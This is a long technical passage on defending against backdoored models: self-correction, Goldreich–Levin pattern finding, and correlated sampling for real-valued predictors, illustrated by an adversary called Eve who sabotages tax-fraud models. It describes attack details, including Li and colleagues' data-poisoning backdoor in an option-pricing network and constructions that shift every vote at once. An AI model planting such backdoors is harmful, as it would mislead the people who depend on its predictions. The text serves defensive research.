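In both examples, the pairs of numbers that go into the program are not uniformly random over all possible pairs. Blum and colleagues avoid this in their corrector for multiplication modulo R, which Warmbrand sets out. The defender splits both factors at random, x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and runs the program on the four pairs of an x part and a y part. Each of these pairs is uniformly random. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of its inputs, wherever they are, all four answers are right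 at least three quarters of the time. The corrector adds the four answers, repeats this 12 ln(1/β) times for a failure probability of β, and takes the most common sum. A failure probability of one in a million requires 166 repetitions, or 664 calls.

Splitting both numbers would also protect addition against placed errors, but the defender would then have to add the pieces without help from the program, which would make the program pointless. The corrector is worthwhile for multiplication because adding is much easier than multiplying.

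### Polynomials over a finite field

The same idea works for a much larger class of functions. A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The simplest are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p. A polynomial has total degree at most d if no term multiplies more than d variables together, counting repeats.

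Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that a polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field is randomly self-reducible with d + 1 queries. Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues extended this result to polynomials over the rational numbers and over number systems in which the order of multiplication matters in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (1991).

The reduction uses a random line through the input of interest, x*. The defender draws a uniformly random direction b and queries the model at the points x* + tb for t = 1, …, d + 1. Each of these points is uniformly random because b is and t isn't zero. Along the line, the polynomial in many variables becomes a polynomial in t alone, with degree at most d, so any d + 1 of its values determine it. The defender finds the polynomial that fits the model's answers and evaluates it at t = 0, which is the point x*.

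Suppose the ground truth is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 3 modulo 11, and the defender wants its value at (2, 5). The degree is 2, so three queries are enough. If the random direction is (1, 3), the calculation runs as follows:

1. The three points are (3, 8), (4, 0) and (5, 3), after reducing modulo 11.
2. An uncorrupted model returns 5, 3 and 7.
3. The only polynomial of degree at most 2 through these values is 3t² + 2.
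4. At t = 0 it equals 2, which is f(2, 5), since 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 and 13 is 2 modulo 11.

Eve might have made the model return 9 at (2, 5), but the defender never queries that point. Eve can spoil this vote only by corrupting the model's output at one of the three points the defender does query. If the model returned 6 instead of 5 at (3, 8), the interpolation would give 5 instead of 2. The defender therefore repeats the procedure in many random directions and takes the most common result.

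Vafa and colleagues require the model to be wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs. If it is wrong on a fraction ε, the chance that at least one of the d + 1 queries hits an error is at most (d + 1)ε, because the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The limit therefore keeps this chance to at most one third. Each vote is then right at least two thirds of the time, and about 250 votes bring the failure probability below one in a million. In the example, the limit is 1/9, so the method works even if Eve corrupts any 13 of the 121 possible inputs.

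The tolerable error shrinks as the degree rises, but it doesn't depend on the number of variables. This independence gives mitigation an advantage over learning. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables can have 176,851 coefficients, and learning it from scratch would require about that many labelled examples. A defender with a suspect model needs four queries per vote, and needs labelled examples only to check the model's accuracy.

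For both linear functions and polynomials, the canonical answer is the true one, and the probability of giving any other answer falls exponentially with the number of votes. These local mitigators therefore meet the strict standard of total variation distance on each input.

### Breaking a function into patterns

The line method doesn't work for polynomials on bit strings, because a line over the field {0, 1} has only two points and the defender needs d + 1 points besides x*. For yes/no functions on bits, Goldwasser and colleagues use a different kind of structure to obtain a global mitigator, which produces a whole clean model.

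Here each bit is +1 or −1. For any set S of positions, the pattern χ_S(x) is the product of the bits of x at those positions. These patterns are the earlier linear functions in new notation. The Fourier coefficient of a function f at S is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. If f also takes only the values +1 and −1, the coefficient equals the share of inputs on which f agrees with the pattern minus the share on which it disagrees. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no correlation.

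Every function f on n bits is a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ patterns, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the coefficients add up to the average of f(x)², which is 1 for a function with values ±1.

Suppose each tax filing consists of 20 yes/no answers, all combinations are equally common, and a filing is fraudulent exactly when at least two of three particular answers are yes. With a, b and c for those three bits, the ground truth is

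majority(a, b, c) = ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc.

Only four of the 1,048,576 patterns on 20 bits have non-zero coefficients, and each of those coefficients has absolute value ½. Goldwasser and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if every non-zero coefficient has absolute value at least τ, so this function is ½-heavy. A τ-heavy function with values ±1 has at most 1/τ² non-zero coefficients, because the squares of its coefficients add up to 1.

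### Finding the large coefficients

The tax office doesn't know which three answers matter. It could estimate the coefficient of any one pattern by querying Eve's model on random inputs, but it can't do this for all 2ⁿ patterns when n is large. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, from 1989, finds the patterns with large coefficients without trying every pattern. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains that the algorithm finds every linear function that agrees with the model on at least a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs, which means every pattern with a coefficient of at least 2ε.

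Self-correction of linear functions stops working at 25% errors because more than one linear function may then fit the model equally well. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm works beyond this limit by returning a list of all the candidates. According to *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025), it was the first algorithm to decode a corrupted message in this way, and it needs on the order of n log n queries.

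A version by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour works by repeated sorting:

1. Divide the patterns into those that include the first bit and those that don't.
2. For each group, estimate the sum of the squared coefficients, and discard the group if the sum is too small to contain a large coefficient.
3. Divide each remaining group according to the second bit, and continue until each group contains a single pattern.

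Few groups can remain after any round, because all the squares add up to 1. Suppose the three relevant answers in the tax example are numbers 4, 9 and 17. After three rounds, one group holds all the weight. The fourth round splits it into two groups with weight ½ each, and the ninth round splits those into four groups with weight ¼ each. At most four groups ever remain, so the office makes at most 160 estimates in all.

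To estimate the weight of a group after k rounds, the algorithm queries the model on two inputs that have the same last n − k bits and independent random values for the first k. It multiplies the two answers, adjusts the sign according to the group's pattern on the first k bits, and averages over many such pairs. Each input on its own is uniformly random, so the queries rarely land on Eve's corrupted inputs. A learner with only random examples can't do this, because two random inputs almost never share a long string of bits.

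### Keeping the names and discarding the weights

The mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues uses Eve's model only to find out which patterns matter:

1. Run Goldreich–Levin on the suspect model to get a list of patterns. The list includes every pattern whose coefficient has absolute value at least 2τ/3 and none with absolute value below τ/2.
2. For each pattern S on the list, estimate the true coefficient from fresh labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) by averaging yᵢχ_S(xᵢ).
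3. Return the sum of the listed patterns with these new weights. For yes/no predictions, return the sign of the sum.

Eve can affect the clean model only through the list, which is the same for every sufficiently accurate model. For yes/no labels, the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, and the ground truth to differ from some τ-heavy function h on at most the same fraction, which is 1/576 in the tax example. Each coefficient of Eve's model is then within τ/3, or 1/6, of the corresponding coefficient of h. Coefficients that are ½ in h are therefore at least 1/3 in her model, and coefficients that are zero in h are at most 1/6. The algorithm keeps everything from 1/3 upwards and drops everything below 1/4, so it returns exactly the four correct patterns, except with negligible probability.

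With an error rate of 1/576, Eve can corrupt about 1,820 of the 1,048,576 possible filings. She could whitelist 1,820 fraudulent combinations of answers, or scatter her errors according to a secret key. Either way, the office gets the same four patterns and estimates their weights from its own audits. If each estimate is within ¼ of the true weight, the sign of the sum is right for every filing, including the ones Eve corrupted. About 500 labelled examples are enough for this accuracy, with a failure probability below one in a million.

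The canonical distribution is the distribution of clean models the office would get by running the same procedure on h. Since the list is almost always the same and the weights don't depend on Eve, the total variation distance between the actual and canonical distributions is negligible. However, cleaning can reduce the guaranteed accuracy. If the suspect model may be wrong on a fraction ε₀ of inputs, the theorem only guarantees that the clean model's error is below a target ε₁, which must be greater than 4ε₀.

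### Why the model has to be so accurate

The argument depends on every permitted model having the same large coefficients. Using functions with real-valued outputs and average squared error as the loss, Goldwasser and colleagues show how this argument fails if the permitted error grows to τ².

Suppose the true score of a filing is ½x₁ + ½x₂, where x₁ records whether the filer has an undeclared foreign account and x₂ whether the deductions are inflated. Both coefficients are ½, so τ² is ¼. Eve could supply the model ½x₂, which leaves out foreign accounts. Its squared error is always (½x₁)² = ¼, so an error limit of τ² would let it through. But x₁ has no effect on this model's output, so no search of the model can reveal that x₁ matters, and the clean model would leave out foreign accounts too. If Eve supplied ½x₁ instead, the clean model would leave out deductions, so she could choose which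 kind of fraud the office overlooks.

A model that can only answer yes or no can't drop a pattern with so little error. Changing its answers on a fraction ε of inputs moves each coefficient by at most 2ε, so removing a coefficient of size τ takes errors on at least τ/2 of all inputs. The published limit for yes/no labels comes from converting them to squared error and is stricter than necessary. With the 2ε bound, the same proof guarantees the right list under a limit of τ/12. In the tax example, this raises the limit from 1/576 to 1/24, or from about 1,820 corrupted filings to about 43,700. The ratio between the two limits becomes much larger when τ is small.

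### When mitigation is cheaper than learning

In the 20-bit example, the office gains nothing from mitigation. If it knew that the rule was a majority of three answers, it could find the right triple without Eve by testing all 1,140 possibilities against fewer than 100 audited filings. Checking that her model's error is below 1/576 would take far more audits.

The advantage appears with more complicated rules. The degree of a function on bits is the size of the largest pattern with a non-zero coefficient. Functions of degree at most d include every yes/no rule that depends on only d of the bits (a d-junta) and every decision tree that checks at most d bits. Goldwasser and colleagues consider d = log₂ n. Every yes/no function of this degree is τ-heavy with τ = 2/n, so their mitigator runs in time polynomial in n, provided the suspect model's error is at most 1/(36n²).

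The office may even be able to check that the ground truth has this structure. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives an algorithm that tests whether a function has degree at most d. The algorithm is likely to accept any such function and to reject any function that differs from all of them on at least a fraction ε of inputs. It uses about 4ᵈ + 1/ε queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and 4ᵈ is n² when d is log₂ n. The office can run the test on Eve's model several times to reduce the chance of a mistake. If the model passes and is also accurate on fresh labelled examples, it is close to both a low-degree function and the ground truth, so the ground truth must be close to that low-degree function, whatever Eve intended. An honest model might still fail, because the test is not guaranteed to accept a function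 that is only close to one of degree at most d.

Learning such functions without a model to query seems much harder. The best-known general method estimates the coefficient of every pattern with at most log₂ n bits, which takes time around n^(log n). With 1,024 bits, there are more than 3 × 10²³ such patterns, while the Goldreich–Levin list has at most about a million. Computer scientists have conjectured since the 1990s that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn log n-juntas from random examples. If that is true, mitigation is possible here in polynomial time even though learning the function is not.

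This advantage is in computing time, not labelled examples. With unlimited time, a learner could search all the juntas on ten of the 1,024 bits and find one with an error below 1% from fewer than 80,000 examples. The mitigator's theorem requires tens of millions for the same accuracy, because it estimates each small coefficient separately. For a junta, the office could use far fewer. The listed patterns together reveal which ten bits matter, and about 10,000 random examples are usually enough to find the right answer for each of their 1,024 combinations. The office would still have to check the accuracy of Eve's model first. Under the published limit, the model may be wrong on no more than one input in 38 million, and checking this would take more audits than any tax office could carry out. Under the looser limit of τ/12, it may be wrong on one in about 6,100, and tens of thousands of audits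 would be enough.

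## Correcting linear and polynomial predictions on real-valued data

Many models take numbers as inputs and return a number, such as the tax a person still owes. Goldwasser and colleagues extend self-correction to these models when the ground truth is close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. As before, the defender queries the suspect model at random points and uses its outputs to compute the answer at the point of interest. But over the real numbers, this magnifies the model's ordinary small errors, and the effect grows with the number of inputs.

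Suppose a filing consists of n figures, scaled so that every filing is a point in the n-dimensional unit ball, the set of points at most distance 1 from the origin. Suppose also that the unpaid tax is close to an affine function h, which is a weighted sum of the figures plus a constant, and that real filings are uniformly distributed over the ball or over some convex set inside it. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

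### Why random shifts fail

To correct a linear function on bit strings, the defender splits the input x* into two strings, each uniformly random on its own. This method doesn't carry over directly to real numbers. Suppose the defender draws a random point u from the unit ball and queries the model at u and at x* − u. Only the second query is a problem. It is a random point from a ball centred on x* instead of the origin, so its distribution depends on an input that Eve may have chosen, and it may not even be a possible filing. In 100 dimensions, if x* is halfway between the centre and the surface, the second query falls outside the unit ball about 99% of the time, and Eve can make the model return anything there without raising its population loss.

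Finite fields avoid this problem because their arithmetic wraps around, so a uniformly random point stays uniformly random when shifted. Real arithmetic doesn't wrap around, so the line method for polynomials also fails. Vafa and colleagues note that points at regular steps along a random line no longer have the right distribution.

### Two random points on one line

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with correlated sampling. The defender draws two points, x and x′, that lie on a straight line with x*. Each point is uniformly distributed on its own, so Eve's model is probably accurate at both.

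Drawing x is easy because it can be any uniformly random point. The choice of x determines a segment that starts at x*, passes through x and ends at the edge of the set. Choosing where to put x′ on this segment is difficult.

Choosing x′ uniformly at random on the segment would put it near x* too often. Take the unit ball with x* at the centre. A uniform position on the segment would put x′ within distance r of the centre with probability r. But a uniformly random point in the ball lies that close with probability only rⁿ, because a ball of radius r has rⁿ times the volume of the unit ball. With n = 100 and r = 0.9, these probabilities are 90% and about 3 in 100,000. Eve could therefore corrupt every filing within radius 0.9 with almost no loss of accuracy, and 90% of the defender's second queries would hit corrupted filings.

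The correct density for the distance is the derivative of rⁿ, which is n·rⁿ⁻¹. The same reasoning works for any convex set and any x*. We can describe each point by its direction from x* and its distance r. A narrow bundle of directions forms a cone whose cross-section grows in proportion to rⁿ⁻¹. Because the set is convex, a ray from x* leaves it only once. So if the edge is at distance t in some direction, the distance of a uniformly random point in that direction has density n·rⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ between 0 and t.

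The full procedure is short:

1. Draw x uniformly from the set.
2. Follow the ray from x* through x to the edge, and measure its length t.
3. Draw a number v uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute r′ = t·v^(1/n).
4. Let x′ be the point on the ray at distance r′ from x*.

The point x′ has the same direction as x, and its distance is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the distance of x. The direction and distance of x′ therefore have the same joint distribution as those of x, so x′ is also uniform.

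A random point has probability zero of landing on any particular line, so its distribution conditional on lying on the line depends on how one thickens the line (the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox). A thin cone gives a density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, and it is the right choice here because every line the defender uses passes through x*. A thin tube gives a uniform distribution, which is why the uniform choice can seem right.

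In high dimensions, both queried points are usually far from x*. Eve therefore gains almost nothing by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of x*, although doing so would defeat randomized smoothing, which queries points near the input.

### Extrapolating back to the input

Along a line through x*, an affine function has the form αr + β, where r is the distance from x* and β is the value at x* itself. Two values at different distances determine β. If x and x′ are at distances r and r′, the defender's estimate is

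g = (1 − λ)·f(x) + λ·f(x′), with λ = r/(r − r′),

where f is the suspect model. The basic mitigator uses many such estimates:

1. Draw a pair x and x′ by correlated sampling.
2. Discard the pair if λ is larger than 4n or smaller than −4n.
3. Otherwise query the model at both points and compute g.
4. Do this for 320s pairs, where s is the security parameter, and return the median of the estimates.

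The failure probability is at most 4e⁻ˢ. The office can bring it below one in a million by setting s to 16. This takes 5,120 pairs and at most 10,240 queries, however many figures a filing contains. The mitigator itself needs no labelled examples.

The method needs a very accurate model. Suppose x* is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, and the two points are at distances 0.99 and 0.98 from it. The estimate is then 99 times the model's prediction at the nearer point minus 98 times its prediction at the farther one. If the two predictions are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the estimate is off by 0.197. Such large weights are typical in n dimensions, because most random points lie in a shell near the edge whose thickness is of order 1/n, so the defender must extrapolate over a distance about n times the gap between the two points. Step 2 removes the pairs whose points are closest together.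 In high dimensions about 78% of pairs survive, though the proof relies on only one in eight.

To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the theorem requires the suspect model to be within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs, and the true label to be within the same distance of some affine function on at least 99% of inputs. For n = 100 and δ = 1, this distance is 0.0005. At a good point, where both bounds hold, the model is within 0.001 of the affine function. A surviving pair multiplies this error by at most 801, so a vote based on two good points is off by at most about 0.8. Bad points can affect at most 32% of the surviving votes, too few to move the median out of this range.

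If the office wants estimates within $50 for filings with 100 figures, Eve's model must be right to within 2.5 cents on 99% of filings.

This is cutoff loss security, with h as the canonical model.

### Moving every vote at once

The median protects against votes that are wrong in different ways, but Eve can also shift all the votes together. Suppose she wants to raise the estimate for a filing at the centre of the 100-dimensional ball. She supplies the model

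f(x) = h(x) + 0.01·(1 − |x|),

where |x| is the distance from the centre. About 99.4% of filings lie beyond distance 0.95, where the added term is less than 0.0005, so the model meets the accuracy requirement. But the added term is itself linear in the distance. Every pair, however the random draws fall, extrapolates to h(x*) + 0.01, and the median of identical wrong answers is the same wrong answer.

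This shift is 20 times larger than the errors the office would see on ordinary filings, but only 1% of the error the theorem allows.

An improved mitigator by Goldwasser and colleagues removes this kind of shift, but it needs labelled examples and further assumes that each label equals an affine function plus benign noise. Benign noise is random, symmetric around zero, independent of the filing, and very unlikely to be much larger than δ/n. The assumption applies only to the labels, so Eve's model can still take any form, but its predictions must now be within δ/n of the label on at least 90% of inputs.

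For each labelled example (x, y), the defender constructs a partner x′ on the same line and computes the vote (1 − λ)·y + λ·f(x′). The vote uses the true label y instead of the model's output at x, so Eve can influence only the second term. She shifts the vote by λ·(f(x′) − y′), where y′ is the label x′ would have.

The defender doesn't know y′, because x′ is an invented filing that no auditor has examined. But x and x′ have the same distribution, and x does have a label. Swapping the roles of the two points gives the quantity

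(f(x) − y)·r′/(r′ − r),

which the defender can compute, and which has exactly the same distribution as Eve's contribution. Subtracting it from the vote cancels her bias on average without revealing whether she introduced one.

The defender has to take the correction from a different pair than the vote, because two quantities from the same pair have the same distribution but depend on each other, so their difference may be asymmetric. In the paper's example, two such quantities take the values (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) with equal probability. Each is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, but their difference is −1 two times out of three and 2 otherwise. With independent pairs, the difference is always symmetric around zero, so the corrected votes are symmetric around h(x*).

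### A mean of medians

The defender now has to find the centre of a symmetric distribution in which up to a third of the values may be wildly wrong. One enormous value can ruin an average. A median resists enormous values but may never converge on the centre, however many values there are. For example, if half the values are one too high and half are one too low, the median keeps landing on one side or the other.

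Goldwasser and colleagues combine the mean and the median in a mean-of-medians estimator. They split m votes into √m batches of √m votes each, take the median of each batch, and average the medians. Taking medians limits the effect of extreme values, and averaging reduces the remaining scatter. Because the votes are distributed symmetrically around h(x*), the batch medians are too, so the estimator's expected value is exactly h(x*).

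Statisticians more often use the reverse, median-of-means, which averages within each batch and then takes the median of the averages. The paper shows by example why this fails here. Two thirds of the values are −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the remaining third equal a huge number c. Even a batch of two contains at least one c with probability 5/9, so most of the averages are huge, and so is their median.

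The example is a little unfair, because all the wild values are on one side and mean-of-medians needs symmetry. On the same data, mean-of-medians would give 1 instead of 0, which is also wrong, but by a bounded amount. For a fairer comparison, suppose 10,000 votes are split into 100 batches of 100, and the wild third is spread evenly between minus a million and plus a million. Median-of-means then typically misses the centre by thousands, while mean-of-medians misses it by about 0.1.

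With s labelled examples and 2s queries, the theorem gives a final error of at most δ·(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4)). If s is √n·ln n and n is large enough, this is below δ/n^(1/10). The error then grows by a factor of n^(9/10), compared with a factor proportional to n for the basic mitigator. The office also needs far fewer labelled examples than the roughly n required to learn the function from scratch.

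These advantages exist only at sizes that nobody will meet in practice. The simplified bound takes effect when n exceeds roughly 10⁵¹. At this accuracy, the proof's bound on the failure probability stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until the office has about 2 × 10¹⁷ labelled examples. The procedure may work much better than the proof guarantees, but the paper reports no experiments that test this.

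Even with a perfect guarantee, Eve could still affect how widely the possible answers scatter around h(x*).

### Polynomials

The basic mitigator also works for polynomials of total degree d if the defender queries d + 1 points on each line, as in the finite-field case. The defender draws x uniformly, adds d more points on the same ray by correlated sampling, fits a polynomial in the distance r to the model's d + 1 outputs, and evaluates it at r = 0. The defender repeats this for s rays and returns the median of the resulting values.

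This takes s(d + 1) queries and no labelled examples. The proof gives a failure probability of at most e^(−s/200), so a one-in-a-million chance of failure for a quadratic function requires about 8,300 queries, again regardless of n. The model may be badly wrong on a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs, or 2.5% for quadratics.

Small errors grow much faster than in the linear case. With points at distances 0.98, 0.99 and 1 from x*, a quadratic extrapolation multiplies the three answers by weights of 4,950, −9,800 and 4,851. An error of 0.0005 in each answer could move the result by nearly 10, compared with less than 0.1 in the linear example. Each additional degree increases the weights by another factor of order n, because each weight is a product of d ratios, each with the small gap between two crowded points as its denominator.

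Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the gaps are usually large enough. With probability at least 5/6, the d + 1 points are all at least 1/(40nd²) of the ray's length apart. The suspect model's error must then be no more than the permitted final error divided by 4·(80nd²)^d, which is O(nd²)^d. For a quadratic in 100 variables, this divisor is about 4 billion. If the office wants estimates within $50, Eve's model must be accurate to about a hundred-millionth of a dollar.

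### Why some error growth is unavoidable

A better algorithm couldn't remove the growth entirely, as Goldwasser and colleagues show with two polynomials on the unit ball. One is zero everywhere. The other, for an even degree d, is

h₁(x) = (1 − |x|²)^(d/2).

h₁ equals 1 at the centre of the ball, but almost all points in a high-dimensional ball lie near the surface, where h₁ is almost zero. It is below n^(−d/4) on all but at most a fraction e^(−√n/2) of inputs. With n = 100 and d = 4, h₁ is below 0.01 on about 99.5% of the ball.

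Suppose Eve's model returns 0 for every input. It is accurate to within 0.01 on nearly all inputs whichever of the two polynomials is the ground truth. A defender who can only query the model gets 0 every time in both cases, so they must give the same answer at the centre, where the true value is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. That answer is off by at least ½ in one of the cases, which is at least 50 times the original error of 0.01. In general, the error grows by a factor of at least ½·n^(d/4).

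The upper and lower bounds both grow as n raised to a power proportional to d, but they differ greatly at practical sizes. For n = 100 and d = 4, the example shows that no method can guarantee a factor below 50, while the theorem's factor is about 10²¹. A much better method for polynomials may therefore exist.

A similar example applies to linear functions if the defender's method has to work on every convex set. Take a 100-dimensional cone of height 1 and two possible ground truths, one that is zero everywhere and one equal to the height above the base. They differ by 1 at the tip, but by at most 0.045 on 99% of the cone's volume. If the model always returns 0, the defender's correction at the tip must be wrong by at least ½ in one of the two cases, which is 11 times the model's maximum error on that 99%. This factor grows in proportion to the dimension n, so the basic linear mitigator is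 the best possible up to a constant, though the constant is large.

Both arguments concern a defender who wants the true value and uses only queries. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a slightly longer argument for polynomials also covers a defender with random labelled examples. Their definition of security requires only closeness to a canonical function, so the arguments don't strictly rule out a mitigator whose canonical answer differs from the truth at such points.

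### Correcting near the origin and extrapolating outwards

Another way to self-correct over the real numbers comes from research on testing whether an unknown function is linear. In 2020, Noah Fleming and Yuichi Yoshida made the random-shift trick work in this setting by first dividing the input x* by a large number γ, which moves it closer to the origin. If γ is large enough, x*/γ − q has almost the same distribution as q, where q is a random Gaussian point. Their tester adds the function's values at these two points, takes the most common sum over many draws of q, and multiplies it by γ.

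In *Low Degree Testing over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022) extend this to polynomials of degree d. They first correct points p inside a tiny ball around the origin by querying p + q, p + 2q, ..., p + (d + 1)q and combining the answers with fixed weights. For a point outside the ball, they correct d + 1 points inside it in the same direction and extrapolate outwards. When the function's values contain small errors, they use a median and a ball of radius (4d)⁻⁶, which is about four millionths for quadratics, so they have to extrapolate very far relative to the ball's size.

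Their tester works for an unknown distribution of inputs, whereas correlated sampling requires the defender to know that inputs are uniform over a particular convex set. But it doesn't give the tax office a usable defence:

- When the values contain errors, the tester promises to accept only functions that are close to a polynomial at every single point. A model with a backdoor isn't, and no number of random tests could confirm that a model is. Arora and colleagues expect their method to tolerate some wrong values too, but they don't work out the details.
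- The queries follow a Gaussian distribution, not the distribution of real filings, so accuracy on real filings guarantees nothing about the answers to them.
- The error grows by a factor of about 2^(n^O(d)), compared with n^O(d) for the mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues, which is exponentially smaller.

*On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) later reduced the number of queries needed for testing by letting many of the corrected values be wrong. This works because a tester needs only one correct value that exposes a violation. A mitigator can't save queries this way, because each filer gets one answer and that answer has to be right.

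### What real regression models would need

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in a neural network that prices a financial option from five numbers, including the time to maturity and the interest rate. They drew the training inputs uniformly from fixed ranges and discarded invalid combinations, so the inputs are close to the uniform distribution that correlated sampling requires.

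The attack makes the network overprice options by about 50% in one small region of inputs. The training set contained 200,000 correct examples. Li and colleagues added 2,000 mislabelled ones inside the region and 8,000 correct ones around it, to confine the overpricing to that region. The backdoor worked on 96.5% of test inputs in the region, while the network's mean error on ordinary inputs rose only from 0.110 to 0.113.

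The linear mitigator would not be guaranteed to remove this backdoor, even if option prices were a linear function of the five inputs. The backdoored network's root-mean-square error was about 0.18 on ordinary inputs and 4.7 in the backdoor region. With n = 5, the theorem's magnification factor is 100. Even on the generous assumption that the network's errors stayed within 0.18 on 99% of inputs, the theorem would only guarantee an answer within 18 of the truth, which is almost four times the network's error in the backdoor region.

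Option prices aren't linear, so the defender would need a polynomial. For one of degree 4 in five variables, the magnification factor is nearly 7 × 10¹⁵. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so even a network with no error beyond rounding would barely meet the requirement.

Li and colleagues tested a defence that does look for the backdoor. It searches for inputs where the network's output differs most from that of a slow but trusted pricing program, removes the suspicious training examples nearby, and retrains the network. This roughly halved the error in the backdoor region compared with retraining on all the examples. They warn that a defender without the training data may miss a very localised backdoor unless the search starts from many points, which may take a lot of computation.

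Another difficulty in searching regression models is the number of possible targets. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out that a backdoored classifier has a limited number of possible target labels, while a regression model's target can be any number, so existing defences can't determine it. It proposes a detector designed for image regression. A mitigator based on self-correction doesn't require knowing the target, but images have far too many inputs for it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so even a linear ground truth would require a model accurate to one three-millionth of the permitted error.

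The linear mitigator saves audits only when filings have thousands of figures. An affine function of 100 variables has 101 unknown coefficients, and the office can estimate them well from a few hundred labelled examples if the noise is small. Checking that Eve's model misses the 0.0005 limit on no more than 1% of filings, with a one-in-a-million risk of error, would take about 1,400 audits without a single miss. The accuracy requirement also becomes stricter as the number of figures grows. With 10,000 figures, the model must be accurate to within one 200,000th of the permitted error.

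Conventional numerical software is better suited to these demands than learned models are. A program that evaluates an affine function of a million variables might have rounding errors of around 10⁻¹². The basic mitigator would magnify these to about 0.00002, which is harmless in most uses, and would still correct any sabotaged inputs. A trained network's errors are usually many orders of magnitude larger, because they come mostly from limited data and an imperfect fit.

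## Which kinds of function can be defended

The mitigators described so far work for linear functions, low-degree polynomials and Boolean functions made up of a few strong patterns. Their only advantage over learning from scratch is that they can query Eve's model on inputs they choose, which learning theorists call making membership queries. For other ground truths, whether mitigation can take less work than learning from scratch depends on whether membership queries reduce that work.

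### Arbitrary input distributions

In 1994, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured that membership queries never help in agnostic learning. An agnostic learner assumes nothing about how the labels arise and must find a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best function in a given class. In *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, Feldman (2009) proved the conjecture for learners that must work for every distribution of inputs.

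The proof uses the VC dimension of a class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Parity functions on 100 bits, for example, have VC dimension 100. Given a learner that uses queries, Feldman builds one that doesn't:

1. Draw enough random labelled examples that every hypothesis has nearly the same error on the sample as on the real distribution. For VC dimension d, about d·log(d/ε)/ε² examples are enough.
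2. Run the original learner as if the sample were the whole world, with every example in it equally likely.
3. When the learner queries an input in the sample, return its label. When it queries any other input, return anything.
4. Output the learner's hypothesis.

The invented answers for inputs outside the sample don't affect which function fits best, because those inputs have probability zero under a distribution that covers only the sample. The original learner works for every distribution, including this one, so it finds a hypothesis that fits the sample well. Step 1 ensures that this hypothesis also fits the real distribution.

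Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to mitigation by supposing that Eve is honest and her model is never wrong. A mitigator is then a learner with membership queries. If it works for every input distribution, Feldman's construction turns it into a learner that is about as fast and doesn't need Eve's model. They conclude that a secure mitigator can't be both distribution-free and faster than learning.

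This conclusion is slightly broader than the proof. The theorem compares running times, and the new learner may need far more labelled examples than the mitigator did. So the theorem doesn't rule out a mitigator that reduces the number of audits the tax office needs without saving computing time. The proof also requires a finished hypothesis from a class of limited VC dimension. A local mitigator never produces a finished hypothesis, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

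### A fixed uniform distribution

Feldman's construction fails for a mitigator that only has to work when inputs are uniformly distributed. A sample of 10,000 strings of 100 bits is far from the uniform distribution over all 2¹⁰⁰ strings. For instance, the self-corrector for linear functions queries a random string r and the shifted string x + r. The chance that a given query falls in the sample is below 10⁻²⁶, so practically every answer would be invented, and if the invented answers were all 0, every vote would be 0 too.

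Feldman proves that if one-way functions exist, some class of functions over uniform inputs is easy to learn agnostically with queries but hard to learn from random examples. An unconditional proof would imply that P ≠ NP, so some assumption is unavoidable for now.

Noisy parities are a more natural example. Suppose the correct label of a 1,000-bit string is the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions, and random noise flips 10% of the labels. A learner could find the positions by solving linear equations if there were no noise, but with noise the best algorithm that Feldman cites takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for n-bit strings, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰ here, ignoring constants. Cryptographers widely assume that no efficient algorithm exists.

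If the suspect model is wrong on at most 5% of inputs, the defender can easily find the secret set of positions. To test a position, the defender takes a random string, flips the bit there, and checks whether the model's answer changes. It should change exactly when the position is in the secret set. Both strings are uniformly random, so a test gives the wrong result at most 10% of the time, wherever Eve placed her errors. Running 25 tests per position and taking the majority result uses 50,000 queries in total and recovers the entire set with a failure probability below one in 5,000.

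But Eve must have obtained an accurate model despite facing the same learning problem. Feldman notes that membership queries can represent access to an expert or the ability to run experiments. For example, Eve might have paid auditors to examine filings she designed. If no vendor has such an advantage, none can sell the tax office a model accurate enough to be worth cleaning.

Decision trees are another class for which queries seem to help. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. According to *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025), a learner with queries can learn trees with polynomially many leaves in polynomial time when inputs are uniformly distributed. Algorithms that use random examples only to estimate averages need at least n^Ω(log n) time.

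But being able to learn a class with queries isn't enough for secure mitigation. An agnostic learner could treat Eve's changes as noise and return an accurate tree, but two different models from Eve might lead to trees that are wrong on different filings, so Eve would still have some choice over which filings the office gets wrong. The mitigator for Boolean functions avoids this because it gets the same list of patterns from every permitted model.

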